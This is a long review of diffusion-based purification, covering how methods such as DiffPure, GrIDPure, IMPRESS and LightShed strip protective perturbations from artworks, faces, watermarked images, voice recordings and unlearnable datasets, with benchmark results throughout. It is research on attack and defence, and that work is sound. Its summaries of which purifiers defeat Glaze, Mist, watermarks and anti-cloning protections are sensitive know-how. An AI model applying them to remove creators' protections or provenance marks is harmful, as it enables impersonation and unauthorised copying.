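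Purification works best against attackers who don't know it is there. Li and colleagues simulated attackers who could only submit pictures and observe the output, or who prepared their attacks on an unprotected classifier. On SVHN, one query-only attack reduced the unprotected classifier's accuracy to 9.08% and that of the best adversarially trained classifier to 67.23%. With DiffPure, accuracy was 92.15%, less than two points below its level on clean pictures. Many real attackers may know no more than these simulated ones. An artist who protects a painting without knowing which purifier a copier will use is in a similar position, so DiffPure's poor results under adaptive attack give the artist little reason to expect the protection to survive.

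### Running cost

Nguyen and colleagues timed purification of ImageNet pictures on one H100, a powerful data-centre graphics processor. DiffPure took 4.13 seconds per picture, their own purifier 1.08 seconds, and an eight-pass method by Lee and Kim 46.98 seconds. At those speeds, a website that receives a million pictures a day would need about 48 H100s running constantly for DiffPure, 13 for Nguyen and colleagues' purifier and 544 for Lee and Kim's method. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* reports that DiffPure took 8.98 seconds per ImageNet picture and 3.93 seconds per tiny CIFAR-10 picture on an older A100.

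Purification can use less compute without becoming much weaker. When Li and colleagues cut DiffPure's denoising from 100 steps to one, using a sampler that adds no fresh noise, robust accuracy stayed at about 41% and clean accuracy fell by less than two points. The best purifier from Dou and colleagues, however, takes about 2.4 times as long as DiffPure on the small images of CIFAR-10.

### When a defence is weaker than reported

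An inflated score can lead an operator to choose the wrong defence. In 2022, DiffPure's reported score of 71.29% looked better than the 66.18% reported for a leading adversarially trained classifier the year before. When Li and colleagues later tested DiffPure against the same kind of perturbation, it scored 45.83%. An operator who had relied on the published figures would have had much less protection against it.

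A defence can even add computation and make a classifier easier to attack. Lee and Kim tested SODEF, a defence that does not use diffusion, on a classifier that had 53.69% robust accuracy without it. SODEF appeared to raise this to 57.76% when the attack used adjoint gradients, but robust accuracy was only 49.28% when the attack used direct gradients.

Defenders of open research can reply that public testing corrects such mistakes, and the history of DiffPure supports them well. Lee and Kim published their lower figure only a year after the original claim, and other groups then confirmed it with different methods. These researchers could test DiffPure because Nie and colleagues had published how it worked.

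The correction is slow and incomplete, though. Exact attacks on purifiers take so much computation that researchers usually test 512 pictures or fewer. With the 256 that Kassis and colleagues used, a measured accuracy near 40% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Lee and Kim's figure of 46.84% seemed final until researchers began to count repeated attempts. An operator who installed DiffPure in 2022 would have to follow the research to learn that the figure had changed.

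If purifiers were kept secret, a company could still sell one with an inflated score, and outsiders would find that score much harder to check.

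## What happens when purification is applied to protected pictures?

Researchers have tested purifiers on protected pictures since 2023. In most of their experiments, an image generator learned more from the purified pictures than from the protected ones, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the protection, the purifier and the measure of success.

### How the protections work

Most of these protections target Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download and fine-tune. Its encoder compresses a picture into a smaller set of numbers, called a latent representation. A denoising network, guided by text, creates or changes pictures in this compressed form, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. *Rethinking the Invisible Protection against Unauthorized Image Usage in Stable Diffusion* (An, Yan and colleagues, 2024) sorts protections by whether they mislead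 only the encoder or also the denoising network.

Glaze misleads only the encoder. It first uses a separate model to repaint the artwork x in another style T, for example turning a Post-Impressionist painting into a Cubist one. It then looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

‖E(x + δ) − E(Ω(x, T))‖²,

where E is the encoder and Ω(x, T) is the repainted version. A limit on LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look to people, keeps δ inconspicuous. The encoder then represents the painting much as it would represent the Cubist version, so a generator fine-tuned on it learns the wrong style. Martin and colleagues explain that the target style has to be moderately different from the artist's own. A very similar style would give weak protection, and a very different one would need visible changes.

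Nightshade does something similar with subjects. To alter a photograph of a dog, it generates a picture of something unrelated, such as a cat, and perturbs the photograph so that its latent representation moves towards the cat's. Many words have few pictures in training collections, so even tens of altered pictures can distort what a generator learns about one of those words. According to Martin and colleagues, the damage also spreads from "dog" to related words such as "wolf" and "puppy". Nightshade therefore does more to penalise people who train on pictures without permission than to protect any one picture.

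PhotoGuard protects photographs from editing. Someone can place a real person in an invented scene by giving a trained image generator one photograph and asking it to repaint the background, without fine-tuning. The simpler version of PhotoGuard perturbs the photograph so that the encoder represents it as a plain grey picture. A version that needs more compute runs the whole generator to find a perturbation that makes the final output resemble the grey picture.

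Anti-DreamBooth protects faces against DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method that teaches a generator a person's appearance from a few photographs by linking that appearance to a rare word. *Fragile by Design* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the protection simulates the copier's fine-tuning in advance. It fine-tunes a trial copy of the generator on clean photographs, adjusts the perturbation to increase that copy's error, trains the simulated copier's generator on the perturbed photographs, and repeats the cycle. This repetition approximates the "min over θ" in the definition of protection, which stands for the copier's fine-tuning.

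In *Rethinking and Red-Teaming Protective Perturbation in Personalized Diffusion Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for why such small changes ruin the training. The perturbation moves a portrait away from the word "person" in the space where the generator compares pictures with text. The picture and its caption no longer match, so the generator links the rare word in the caption to the noise pattern, which is easier to learn than the face. Random noise of the same strength had no such effect.

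The protections have weaknesses even without a purifier. Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2023) found in *Can Protective Perturbation Safeguard Personal Data from Being Exploited by Stable Diffusion?* that the protections work less well if the copier leaves the generator's text encoder unchanged during fine-tuning. They also weaken when the copier mixes protected pictures with unprotected ones. Most artists and private people have older pictures online, and they can't protect copies that others have already downloaded.

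### IMPRESS and the Glaze team's reply

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023) built *IMPRESS*, one of the first purifiers aimed at these protections, to test the protections rather than to defend classifiers. They noticed that when Stable Diffusion compresses and restores a clean picture, it comes back almost unchanged, but a picture protected with Glaze comes back visibly altered because its latent representation is misleading. IMPRESS adjusts the protected picture until compressing and restoring it changes it little, while keeping it similar in appearance to the protected version.

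Researchers fine-tuned a generator on 24 works by one artist at a time and used a classifier to assign the generated pictures to one of 39 genres. An imitation counted as successful if the artist's genre was among the classifier's top three guesses, which would happen about 8% of the time by chance. The success rate was 90.8% for clean works, 42.5% for works protected with Glaze and 87.0% for protected works purified with IMPRESS. A second classifier gave 95.4%, 42.9% and 82.3%. With the second classifier, JPEG compression raised the success rate for protected works only to 67.6%, so IMPRESS was clearly more effective than compression.

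Purification did little to undo PhotoGuard's protection. Cao and colleagues compared edits of protected photographs with edits of the clean originals, using a similarity score where 1 means identical. Protection reduced the score to 0.41. IMPRESS raised it to 0.49, and JPEG compression to 0.52.

Shan, Wu and colleagues, who developed Glaze, responded the same year in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023). They ran the purifier with code its inventors supplied and raised several objections.

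Shan and colleagues object mainly to the choice of artists. Cao and colleagues had concentrated on famous historical painters such as Monet and Van Gogh, whose styles Stable Diffusion could already imitate before any fine-tuning. Glaze is meant mainly for living artists, whose styles the model imitates much less well. When Shan and colleagues trained the model on purified works by two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim Van Deun, it produced images with many visible artefacts. IMPRESS also did badly with smooth styles, even historical ones such as Ivan Aivazovsky's seascapes and Ivan Shishkin's realist landscapes, where a purifier has to recover an even surface very precisely.

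Shan and colleagues also questioned how success was measured. A classifier will label a very poor Cubist painting "Cubist", so an imitation can score highly even if nobody would buy it. They had stopped using this measure themselves in October 2023. Finally, IMPRESS damaged clean pictures by blurring them and removing texture. This would be a nuisance for a copier who purifies every picture because he doesn't know which ones are protected.

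The point about living artists is probably the most important. A generator already trained on Monet's work may need only partly cleaned pictures to imitate him, because it can rely on what it learned before. It can't do that for an illustrator with a small following. However, the evidence consists of sample pictures for four artists, selected by the makers of the tool under attack, with no measured success rate. The objection to the classifier also affects Glaze, because Cao and colleagues took the measure from the original Glaze paper. If the measure exaggerates the success of purification, the earlier evidence that Glaze works also needs to be re-examined.

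Another reason to treat the dispute as out of date is that Cao and colleagues tested their own reconstruction of Glaze, based on the April 2023 version of its paper, and the Glaze team has since updated the tool. Later work examined other purifiers, as well as protections for faces.

Section 1201 of US copyright law prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to protected works. Shan and colleagues ended by asking whether Glaze counts as such a measure, and whether purifying a glazed picture would then be unlawful. The question was open when they wrote, and it remains relevant to any purifier.

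### From DiffPure to GrIDPure

IMPRESS was made for protected pictures, so it provides little evidence about the dual use of defences. More direct evidence comes from a study by Zhao and colleagues, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2024, which ran DiffPure, a method designed to defend classifiers, on pictures protected with Anti-DreamBooth, Glaze and AdvDM. AdvDM is a simpler protection that increases the generator's training error without simulating fine-tuning.

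DiffPure worked on protected pictures, but light noise left some of the perturbation in place, and heavier noise changed the picture's structure too much for someone who wants to copy the lines of a Picasso. DiffPure also processed smaller pictures than Stable Diffusion needs for fine-tuning.

Zhao and colleagues therefore adapted it into GrIDPure, which divides a picture into overlapping sections, purifies each one lightly, joins them, and blends the result with the previous version of the picture. It repeats this process several times. The table shows the quality of the pictures that a generator produced after fine-tuning on purified pictures, measured by FID, the statistical distance between generated and real pictures. A lower FID is better for the copier.

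| Pictures | Protection | DiffPure, less noise | DiffPure, more noise | GrIDPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | AdvDM | 192.9 | 117.7 | 121.4 |
| Faces | Anti-DreamBooth | 145.3 | 133.9 | 125.5 |
| Paintings | AdvDM | 203.5 | 214.2 | 203.4 |
| Paintings | Anti-DreamBooth | 196.4 | 200.4 | 197.3 |
| Paintings | Glaze | 200.6 | 202.9 | 195.3 |

By this measure GrIDPure improved only slightly on DiffPure, and sometimes not at all, but it preserved the picture much better. For pictures protected with AdvDM, structural similarity to the clean original (where 1 means identical) was 0.92 after GrIDPure and 0.70 or less after DiffPure. Modest changes thus made a purifier designed for classifiers more useful to copiers, without a new kind of model.

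Purification was also quick at this scale. GrIDPure needed about two minutes per picture on one graphics processor, so 24 paintings would take less than an hour. Glaze took about ten minutes to protect a picture. GrIDPure's speed would be a problem for a website with a million uploads a day, but it hardly matters to someone who wants to copy a single artist's style.

Purifiers may not always be needed to undo a picture's protection. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a generator on faces protected with AdvDM and measured an FID of 424.7, against 119.8 for clean faces. Blurring the protected faces lowered the FID to 119.2 and JPEG compression lowered it to 129.8, although both reduce picture quality. These operations helped much less on paintings. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that purification suits photographs and modern styles better than oil paintings, because it can remove paint texture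 along with the perturbation.

### Later comparisons

In 2024, Liu, Chen and colleagues compared purifiers on a wider range of protections. They protected photographs of four people with seven methods: AdvDM, PhotoGuard, Glaze, three variants of Anti-DreamBooth, and MetaCloak, which its designers had trained to withstand image processing. After purifying the photographs, they used them to fine-tune a generator with DreamBooth. They then measured how closely the generated faces matched the real person and how good the pictures looked, both on scales from −1 to 1. The table gives averages across the seven protections, calculated from their results.

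| Treatment of the photographs | Identity match | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|
| Never protected | −0.13 | 0.15 |
| Protected, not purified | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| DiffPure | −0.39 | −0.57 |
| Blurring | −0.16 | −0.57 |
| IMPRESS | −0.22 | −0.42 |
| GrIDPure | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| Method of Liu, Chen and colleagues | 0.23 | 0.63 |

DiffPure barely improved the identity match on average, and made it worse against Glaze. GrIDPure recovered most of the lost identity match and about two fifths of the lost quality. Blurring recovered nearly as much of the identity match but left the pictures looking worse than the protected ones.

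Liu, Chen and colleagues' own method combines photo restoration with a change to the fine-tuning, which teaches the generator to associate any remaining noise with a separate phrase. It scored well above unprotected photographs, so it must do more than recover the originals. Restoration software makes faces sharper and more polished, which raises the quality scores. The identity scores are also hard to interpret, because a generator trained on clean photographs should resemble the person, yet it scored below zero. The ranking of purifiers is therefore more informative than any single score, but it is based on only four people.

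Chen and colleagues reached a more worrying conclusion about DiffPure in 2025. Their identity score for clean photographs was 0.69, as one would expect from a generator that has learned a face. The table shows the scores for one person under four protections. SimAC and DisDiff refine Anti-DreamBooth, and HF-ADB changes a picture's fine detail more strongly, which is intended to make the changes harder to remove.

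| Protection | Not purified | Ordinary filters | DiffPure | GrIDPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| SimAC | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| DisDiff | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| HF-ADB | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Either diffusion-based purifier removed most of Anti-DreamBooth's effect and nearly all of SimAC's and DisDiff's. HF-ADB had hardly protected the face even before purification. When Chen and colleagues asked for a camera portrait instead of a simple photo, Anti-DreamBooth left 90% of the generated pictures without a detectable face before purification and 30% after DiffPure.

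The two studies disagree about whether DiffPure helps a copier. They used different face-matching software and probably different amounts of noise, and Chen and colleagues' full table covers only one person, though a second person showed the same trend. GrIDPure restored much of the identity match in both studies, so the case against current face protections doesn't depend on which study is right about DiffPure. It also doesn't depend on diffusion models, because ordinary filters gave a higher identity score than either purifier for three of the four protections.

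### Tools built to remove protections

The stated purpose of more recent tools is to remove protection. LightShed (2025) exploits the regularity of protective patterns to detect them, and subtracts its estimate of the pattern from the picture. Its designers trained a network to suppress the picture's content and reconstruct only the added pattern. If the reconstructed pattern carries more information than a set threshold, LightShed treats the picture as protected. According to Martin and colleagues' summary of the results, the network accurately reconstructed patterns from several families of protection, including Glaze and Nightshade, even when an artist had combined protections or someone had moderately processed the picture afterwards.

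DiffPure learned what ordinary pictures look like and removes whatever doesn't fit, while LightShed learned what protective perturbations look like. LightShed therefore needs examples of a protection to train on, but it can leave the rest of the picture alone. This difference matters for the question of misuse because LightShed would not be used to defend a classifier against unknown attacks.

In *Bypassing Copyright Protection in Diffusion-based Customization via Two-Stage Latent Feature Optimization*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that purifiers such as DiffPure, GrIDPure and IMPRESS remove perturbations "blindly", without regard to what the protection has disrupted. In their analysis, a protection breaks the link between a picture and its latent representation. Their method repairs the representation inside the generator, first by reducing its noise and then by adjusting it until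 it decodes to the picture that people see. They report that generators imitate protected pictures better with this method than with any of the three purifiers. The method requires access to the generator's internal parts, which a copier has with a downloaded model but not with a closed commercial service.

Xu and colleagues note that DiffPure was originally a defence and describe it as "a potent copyright attack". Researchers in this area no longer dispute that it is useful for stripping protections, and it is the baseline that new removal methods have to beat.

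### The order of moves

DiffPure is known for removing protections from pictures, which seems inconsistent with its poor record of defending classifiers against adaptive attacks. One might expect artists to exploit the same weaknesses by designing perturbations that survive purification.

Part of the explanation is that the copier moves last. For someone who attacks a classifier behind a known purifier P, the problem is:

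given P, choose δ to maximise J(f(P(x + δ)), y).

Adding the purifier to the owner's problem gives:

choose δ to maximise min over P and θ of L(P(x + δ); θ).

Here f is the classifier, J its error, θ the copier's generator and L that generator's training error. The minimum covers every purifier that leaves something worth copying and that a copier might use while the picture is still worth copying. Each new purifier gives the copier another option, so it can lower the minimum but can't raise it.

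An attacker who wants to get a hostile picture past a content filter needs to succeed only once, and a better purifier released later doesn't undo the damage. An owner who protects pictures needs the protection to keep working, because a copier can keep the files and try again years later. The copier can also check the result. If the fine-tuned generator produces distorted faces, he knows that something is wrong with the pictures and can try another method.

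An and colleagues found that IMPRESS could not overcome Mist, a 2023 protection that misleads both the encoder and the denoising network. A painter who read that result might have switched from Glaze to Mist and published with some confidence. In 2024 An and colleagues introduced INSIGHT, which uses a photograph of the protected picture as a guide to what people see and adjusts the file until the generator represents the two alike. INSIGHT defeated Mist, and across ten protections human judges preferred its results to those of the best earlier method in 93.9% of comparisons. From then on, any Mist-protected painting that a copier had downloaded in 2023 was exposed, and the painter could do nothing about it.

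Owners have struggled even when they knew the purifier in advance, so timing isn't the whole explanation. Cao and colleagues added a term to Glaze to make protected pictures pass IMPRESS's test. Imitation still succeeded 81.9% of the time after purification, compared with 87.0% for ordinary Glaze. Zhao and colleagues computed perturbations through DiffPure, much as an adaptive attacker would. These perturbations protected less well than ordinary ones before purification and still failed after it.

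Zhao and colleagues suggest that the owner of a picture has a harder task than an attacker, because the owner has to corrupt everything a generator might learn from the picture, while an attacker only has to push a picture over the boundary between two labels. Purification is also partly random. Yang and colleagues found that repeated purifications of the same picture differed from one another far more than a clean picture differs from its protected version. A perturbation that depends on exact pixel values is therefore unlikely to survive purification.

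In one test, knowing the purifier clearly helped the owner, but much less when the copier also used the special fine-tuning. Liu, Chen and colleagues designed a perturbation against the restoration step of their own method, with a large budget of 16/255. It lowered the average of identity match and quality from 0.29 to −0.01 without the fine-tuning, but only from 0.10 to 0.08 with it. The copier chooses whether to use the fine-tuning after the owner has published.

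### Can a protection survive purification?

Yang and colleagues designed AntiPure in 2025 to attack the purifier, rather than to carry a perturbation intact through it to the generator. The attack makes the purifier produce a flawed picture so that the generator learns the flaws.

They identify three reasons why it is difficult for protective perturbations to mislead a purifier. A diffusion-based purifier that works directly on pixels has no encoder, which is the part of Stable Diffusion that perturbations mislead most easily. Its parameters are also fixed, so a perturbation can't corrupt its training as it does when a copier fine-tunes a model on protected pictures. Finally, purification starts from a picture with limited noise, so the large shapes are already set and only fine detail can go wrong.

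One part of AntiPure's objective increases the high-frequency detail, meaning the fastest changes from pixel to pixel, in the purifier's estimate of the clean picture. Another part makes the purifier respond in nearly the same way at different noise levels, although each level needs a different correction.

In the main test, Yang and colleagues protected photographs of 50 people from each of two collections, purified them thoroughly with GrIDPure and used them to fine-tune a generator with DreamBooth. A lower identity match between the generated images and the person means better protection. On the first collection the match was 0.611 with AntiPure and 0.642 with Anti-DreamBooth. On the second it was 0.548 with AntiPure and 0.592 with the best of the other four protections. AntiPure also did best on identity match with a second fine-tuning method, and its perturbations were among the least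 noticeable.

The advantage is real but small. AntiPure reduced the identity match by about 12% from the 0.694 measured for unprotected photographs from the first collection. Some of that reduction may come from the purifier, because the unprotected photographs in this comparison had not been purified. Face-detection software still found a face in about nine out of ten generated pictures, roughly as many as without protection.

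AntiPure also works best against copiers who purify heavily. After the lightest purification in the study, the identity match was 0.636 with AntiPure and 0.602 with the older Anti-DreamBooth, where a lower match means better protection. After the heaviest, it was 0.599 with AntiPure and 0.639 with Anti-DreamBooth. An owner choosing between the two would have to guess how heavily the copier will purify.

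Yang and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They present AntiPure as a diagnostic tool and a complement to other protections, and designed it assuming that the owner knows the purifier's model. They accept that faces will remain structurally intact, and aim instead for flaws that let people recognise a generated picture as fake. This could help someone who needs to show that a photograph is forged, but it offers less to a person who doesn't want the forgery to exist, or to an artist whose customers would accept a slightly grainy imitation.

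AntiPure, too, must be applied before a copier chooses a purifier. Its perturbations exploit a particular kind of purifier, and the copier can switch to one that works differently, such as the photo restoration of Liu, Chen and colleagues or the latent repair of Xu and colleagues. Such protections may still be worth using, because getting around them takes time and skill, and many copiers will have little of either. But an owner can expect them only to delay copying, for an unknown length of time.

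### Laboratory results and real use

In these experiments, the people copying protected pictures are researchers who know which protection they have to beat. Zhao and colleagues describe a hypothetical "image exploiter" who gathers pictures from the internet and may purify them before fine-tuning. An and colleagues describe an invented painter, Vincent, who moves from one protection to the next as each one fails. They also cite a real fraud from February 2024, in which fake generated content cost a multinational company more than $25 million. That case is evidence that convincing fakes do harm, but An and colleagues don't claim that anyone had to remove a protection to make the fakes.

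Success rates in laboratory tests don't measure how often people purify protected pictures elsewhere. That frequency would depend on how many owners use protections, how many copiers encounter them, and how many of those copiers remove them rather than download someone else's unprotected work. It would also be hard to observe, because copiers have good reason to keep quiet, and pictures generated after successful purification may look much like those from a generator trained on clean files.

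The scores in these experiments also don't directly measure what an artist loses. Most of the recent experiments use faces, because software can measure resemblance between them, but there is no equally good measure for style. Shan and colleagues point out that ordinary online judges often lack the expertise to assess an imitation, and that professional artists can be too expensive to hire for large studies. Several results also come from older generators, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the Glaze team used, and 2.1, which Chen and colleagues used. A copier today could choose a newer generator, and a protection computed for one generator may be weaker against another.

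## What else can purification remove?

People other than artists also add faint signals to files on purpose. Companies hide watermarks in pictures to record where the pictures came from, people alter recordings of their speech to prevent voice cloning, and dataset owners alter their data so that a classifier trained on it learns very little. A purifier has no information about what these signals are for, so how much of a signal survives depends mostly on its size and on how closely it resembles ordinary content.

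### Invisible watermarks

An invisible watermark is a hidden signal in a file that a detector can read. A photographer can use one to prove ownership, so erasing it harms the photographer. A company can also watermark every picture its image generator makes, so that others can recognise the pictures as artificial. Erasing that watermark harms anyone who then mistakes the picture for a real one.

Many watermarks encode a short message in bits. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages*, purified watermarked pictures with DiffPure at four strengths and measured the share of bits each decoder still read correctly. Guessing gets about 50%. The table compares HiDDeN, a scheme from 2018, with four newer ones. PSNR is a standard measure of similarity to the original picture, and the second column converts it into the typical change to each colour value.

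| PSNR after purification | Typical change, out of 255 | HiDDeN | TrustMark | CIN | MBRS | Watermark Anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30.1 dB | 8 | 88.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 28.4 dB | 10 | 65.2% | 98.3% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| 27.0 dB | 11 | 56.2% | 74.9% | 82.3% | 85.1% | 71.3% |
| 24.9 dB | 14 | 51.6% | 54.3% | 61.9% | 64.8% | 49.1% |

A watermark can lose its value as evidence long before its accuracy falls to 50%. In a 32-bit message, 88.6% accuracy is about 28 correct bits. If a decoder's output on unmarked pictures were random, about one picture in 100,000 would match at least that many bits by chance. At 65.2%, or about 21 correct bits, one in 18 would.

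The newer schemes survived the two milder treatments almost intact, so erasing their watermarks degrades the picture more. Sander and colleagues' own watermark changes each colour value by about 3, and the purification that reduced it to chance changed each value by nearly five times as much. Sander and colleagues concede that their scheme shares this weakness with the others, but argue that removal by purification requires a capable adversary and is less likely in everyday use. Some schemes can be defeated without a purifier, as changes such as cropping and rotation reduced MBRS and CIN to about 50% on average.

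### How far can a watermark resist?

Nie and colleagues proved that noise makes clean and perturbed pictures harder to tell apart, but their theorem gives no amount. Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, derived one for watermarks. They add up two errors: the share of watermarked pictures that a detector misses (evasion error) and the share of unmarked pictures that it wrongly flags (spoofing error). After purification, every possible detector satisfies

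evasion error + spoofing error ≥ 1 − erf(√α · W / (2√(2(1 − α)))).

As before, α falls as the purifier adds more noise. W is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance between marked and unmarked pictures when they are paired as closely as possible. The function erf rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. For a subtle watermark, W is small, so the right-hand side is close to 1, which is the total error of a detector that guesses. The bound holds for any denoiser applied after the noise.

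In the CIFAR-10 example from the discussion of DiffPure, a perturbation that used the whole budget of 8/255 had a length of about 3.5. For a watermark of that length, the two errors must add up to at least 16% at the heavier noise level, while the minimum at the lighter level is close to zero. For a watermark of length 1, the minimum is 69% at the heavier level and 14% at the lighter one.

However, a watermark's length grows with the number of pixels. A watermark that changes each value by about 3 has a length near 11 on a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels. At that length, the bound is practically zero at both noise levels unless W is much smaller than the length. The theorem may therefore guarantee little about watermarks on larger pictures, although DiffPure removed several of them in practice.

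*On the Information-Theoretic Fragility of Robust Watermarking under Diffusion Editing* (Ni, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the information about the hidden message falls to zero as noise increases without limit. This result is not as strong as it sounds, because the noise also removes the information about the picture, which a thief wants to keep.

Saberi and colleagues also tested watermark removal with a diffusion model from the DiffPure work, which lowered the detectors' AUROC to below 0.65 for three subtle watermarks. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random watermarked picture higher than a random unmarked one, so 0.5 means guessing. According to Saberi and colleagues, *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2023) reached a similar conclusion about subtle watermarks at about the same time.

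The TreeRing watermark, which a generator applies while it makes a picture, withstood purification. The marked picture differs a great deal from the one the generator would have made without it, but nobody sees damage because there is no original to compare it with. A photographer can't use this approach, because the photograph already exists. TreeRing is also vulnerable to adversarial examples. Saberi and colleagues cut its detector's AUROC to 0.14 with examples computed against a substitute detector they had trained. In principle, a purifier might help the watermark's owner by weakening the attacker's perturbation before the detector processes the picture.

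A watermark added to an existing picture could resist purification by becoming part of the visible content. *FeatMark* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one that retested DiffPure) uses this approach to identify imitations. It chooses a small feature that suits the pictures, such as a faint plant emblem among leaves, and perturbs the pictures before publication so that a generator fine-tuned on them reproduces the feature. The owner then uses a private reader to check suspected imitations for the feature.

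Regenerating the imitations with a diffusion model reduced FeatMark's bit accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.02, and IMPRESS had almost no effect. A method that adds noise and then enlarges the picture caused the largest losses, of 0.20 to 0.31 in most tests, but the mark remained readable. FeatMark's reader is trained to output the opposite message for unmarked pictures, so these usually score near 0 instead of 0.5. A marked picture that falls from 0.99 to 0.76 therefore still stands out. For the same reason, FeatMark's figures aren't comparable with those for HiDDeN.

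Some of the comparisons with rival schemes look doubtful. The *FeatMark* paper lists an accuracy loss of 0.99 for Stable Signature, a watermark whose accuracy started at about 0.99. That would make every bit wrong, but erasing a message should leave about half the bits right. FeatMark is also vulnerable to cropping, which reduced its accuracy on paintings from 0.99 to 0.26 because it can cut off the feature.

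The paper models a copier who processes the finished imitations. Purifying the downloaded pictures before training could be a harder test, because those pictures carry the feature only as a faint perturbation of the kind that purifiers weaken. FeatMark gives the owner evidence after imitation but doesn't prevent it.

### Protections for voices

Modern voice-cloning systems can imitate a speaker from a few seconds of audio. They first convert the recording into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that represents how the voice sounds. Tools such as AntiFake add a faint perturbation to the recording so that the embedding describes someone else. Attackers perturb recordings in much the same way so that speaker-verification systems, which banks and others use to check a caller's identity, mistake one speaker for another.

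Audio purifiers began as defences. AudioPure, an adaptation of DiffPure to sound, protected systems that recognise spoken commands. In *De-AntiFake*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether AudioPure and similar defences would also undo protections against voice cloning. They took recordings of 25 speakers, applied three protections, and passed the results through purifiers and then up to six cloning systems. The table gives the share of clones that a verification system accepted as the real speaker. WaveGuard uses ordinary signal processing, while DualPure, WavePurifier and AudioPure use diffusion models. PhonePuRe is Fan and colleagues' own method.

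| Treatment of the protected speech | AntiFake | AttackVC | VoiceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| WaveGuard | 15.9% | 31.7% | 26.2% |
| DualPure | 3.7% | 11.8% | 11.3% |
| WavePurifier | 29.9% | 53.6% | 42.3% |
| AudioPure | 40.1% | 73.4% | 65.6% |
| PhonePuRe | 66.0% | 75.0% | 72.3% |

AudioPure undid much of all three protections, although its designers built it for a different task. Another defence, DualPure, made clones of AntiFake-protected recordings less convincing than they were without purification. AudioPure's effect on AntiFake also varied between cloning systems, which the average does not show. For the four systems that AntiFake had targeted directly, AudioPure raised the acceptance rate from about 4% to 39%. It changed little for the other two, against which AntiFake had offered much less protection to begin with.

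Fan and colleagues explain that a purifier for speech commands needs to keep only the coarse features that determine the label, whereas cloning depends on finer ones. AudioPure's output made different speakers sound more alike to the cloning systems. PhonePuRe adds a second model that repairs this distortion, guided by the speech sounds in the transcript. Its designers could train that model without protected recordings because clean and protected speech look similar after purification, much as the DiffPure theorem would suggest. Most of the result was already available from the defence. Purification alone gave an average acceptance rate of 59.7%, and the repair raised it to 71.1%.

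In a listening test with 20 people, clones from purified recordings also sounded more like the real speaker than clones from protected ones.

Fan and colleagues then gave the speaker full knowledge of the purifier, but one verification system still accepted more than 80% of the clones. They take this as evidence that speakers will struggle to adapt. The test is weaker than it sounds because it relied on BPDA and adjoint gradients, the same shortcuts that had made DiffPure look too strong as a defence. Here, poor gradients would make the speaker's protection look too weak, so a speaker with better gradients might protect their voice better.

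Later tests of voice protections disagree, mainly because they use different purifiers. *TTS-Guard* (2026) reports that Fan and colleagues' purifier reduced AntiFake's protection rate from 0.97 to 0.41. *RVCBench* (2026) finds that a standard denoiser generally isn't enough to restore a voice protected with SPEC, the method behind SafeSpeech. *SceneGuard* (2025) calls such protections fragile because denoising raised the similarity between SafeSpeech clones and the real speaker from 0.204 to 0.284. The last two results are compatible, since the denoiser weakened the protection without restoring the voice.

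*Silence-the-Mimic* (2026) reports that verification systems rejected over 90% of clones made from its protected recordings, even after filtering and a standard reconstruction of the sound. This is encouraging, but surviving filters is poor evidence that a protection will survive a diffusion model. AntiFake withstood WaveGuard's signal processing almost completely but lost much of its effect to AudioPure, which uses a diffusion model.

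The damage a purifier does sometimes helps the owner. *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (2026) studies recordings in which software has disguised the speaker's voice and an extra perturbation makes the speaker harder to identify. Most purifiers weakened the perturbation but also distorted the speech, which made identification harder again.

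*TTS-Guard* is a fingerprinting method for checking whether a commercial service runs a stolen voice model. The model's owner sends the service specially perturbed audio and examines the reply. A service running a stolen model can purify the incoming audio, but this lowers the quality of the voices it sells. *TTS-Guard* kept a protection rate of 0.83 against the purifier that reduced AntiFake's rate to 0.41.

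A purifier could also be designed to serve defence better than misuse, because a verification system can work with noisy audio, whereas someone who clones a voice usually wants a clean result. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, found that adding noise provides most of AudioPure's protection for verification systems, and that removing the noise afterwards contributes little. They replaced the slow denoising with a network that chooses helpful noise and takes about 14 milliseconds per second of speech. However, they also offer an optional denoiser that improves the sound, so the design does not fully separate defence from misuse.

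### Unlearnable and poisoned datasets

Owners can make a dataset "unlearnable" by adding a small perturbation to every picture. The usual perturbation is so easy to learn that a classifier trained on the pictures links it to the label and learns little about the subjects. The classifier reaches a low training error but fails on pictures without the perturbation.

*Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* (2023) presents a diffusion-based purifier that makes unlearnable pictures learnable again. The method repeatedly pulls the result back towards the input to preserve the subject. It can also adapt its diffusion model to unprotected pictures of the same kind, which are nearly always available because owners can't perturb every picture.

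Newer protections move the change away from individual pixels. *Latent Diffusion Unlearning* (2025) perturbs a picture's compressed representation and reports better resistance to DiffPure than earlier methods. *DiffUE* (2026) changes a picture's meaning-level features, so the result looks natural but differs in content from the original. It claims that the result remains unlearnable even against advanced attempts to recover it. FeatMark takes the same approach to watermarks. *SceneGuard* protects voices similarly, by adding background noise that listeners can hear. A larger change is harder to purify away, but the owner has to publish something that differs more from the original. The designers tested their own protections, so the results still need independent confirmation.

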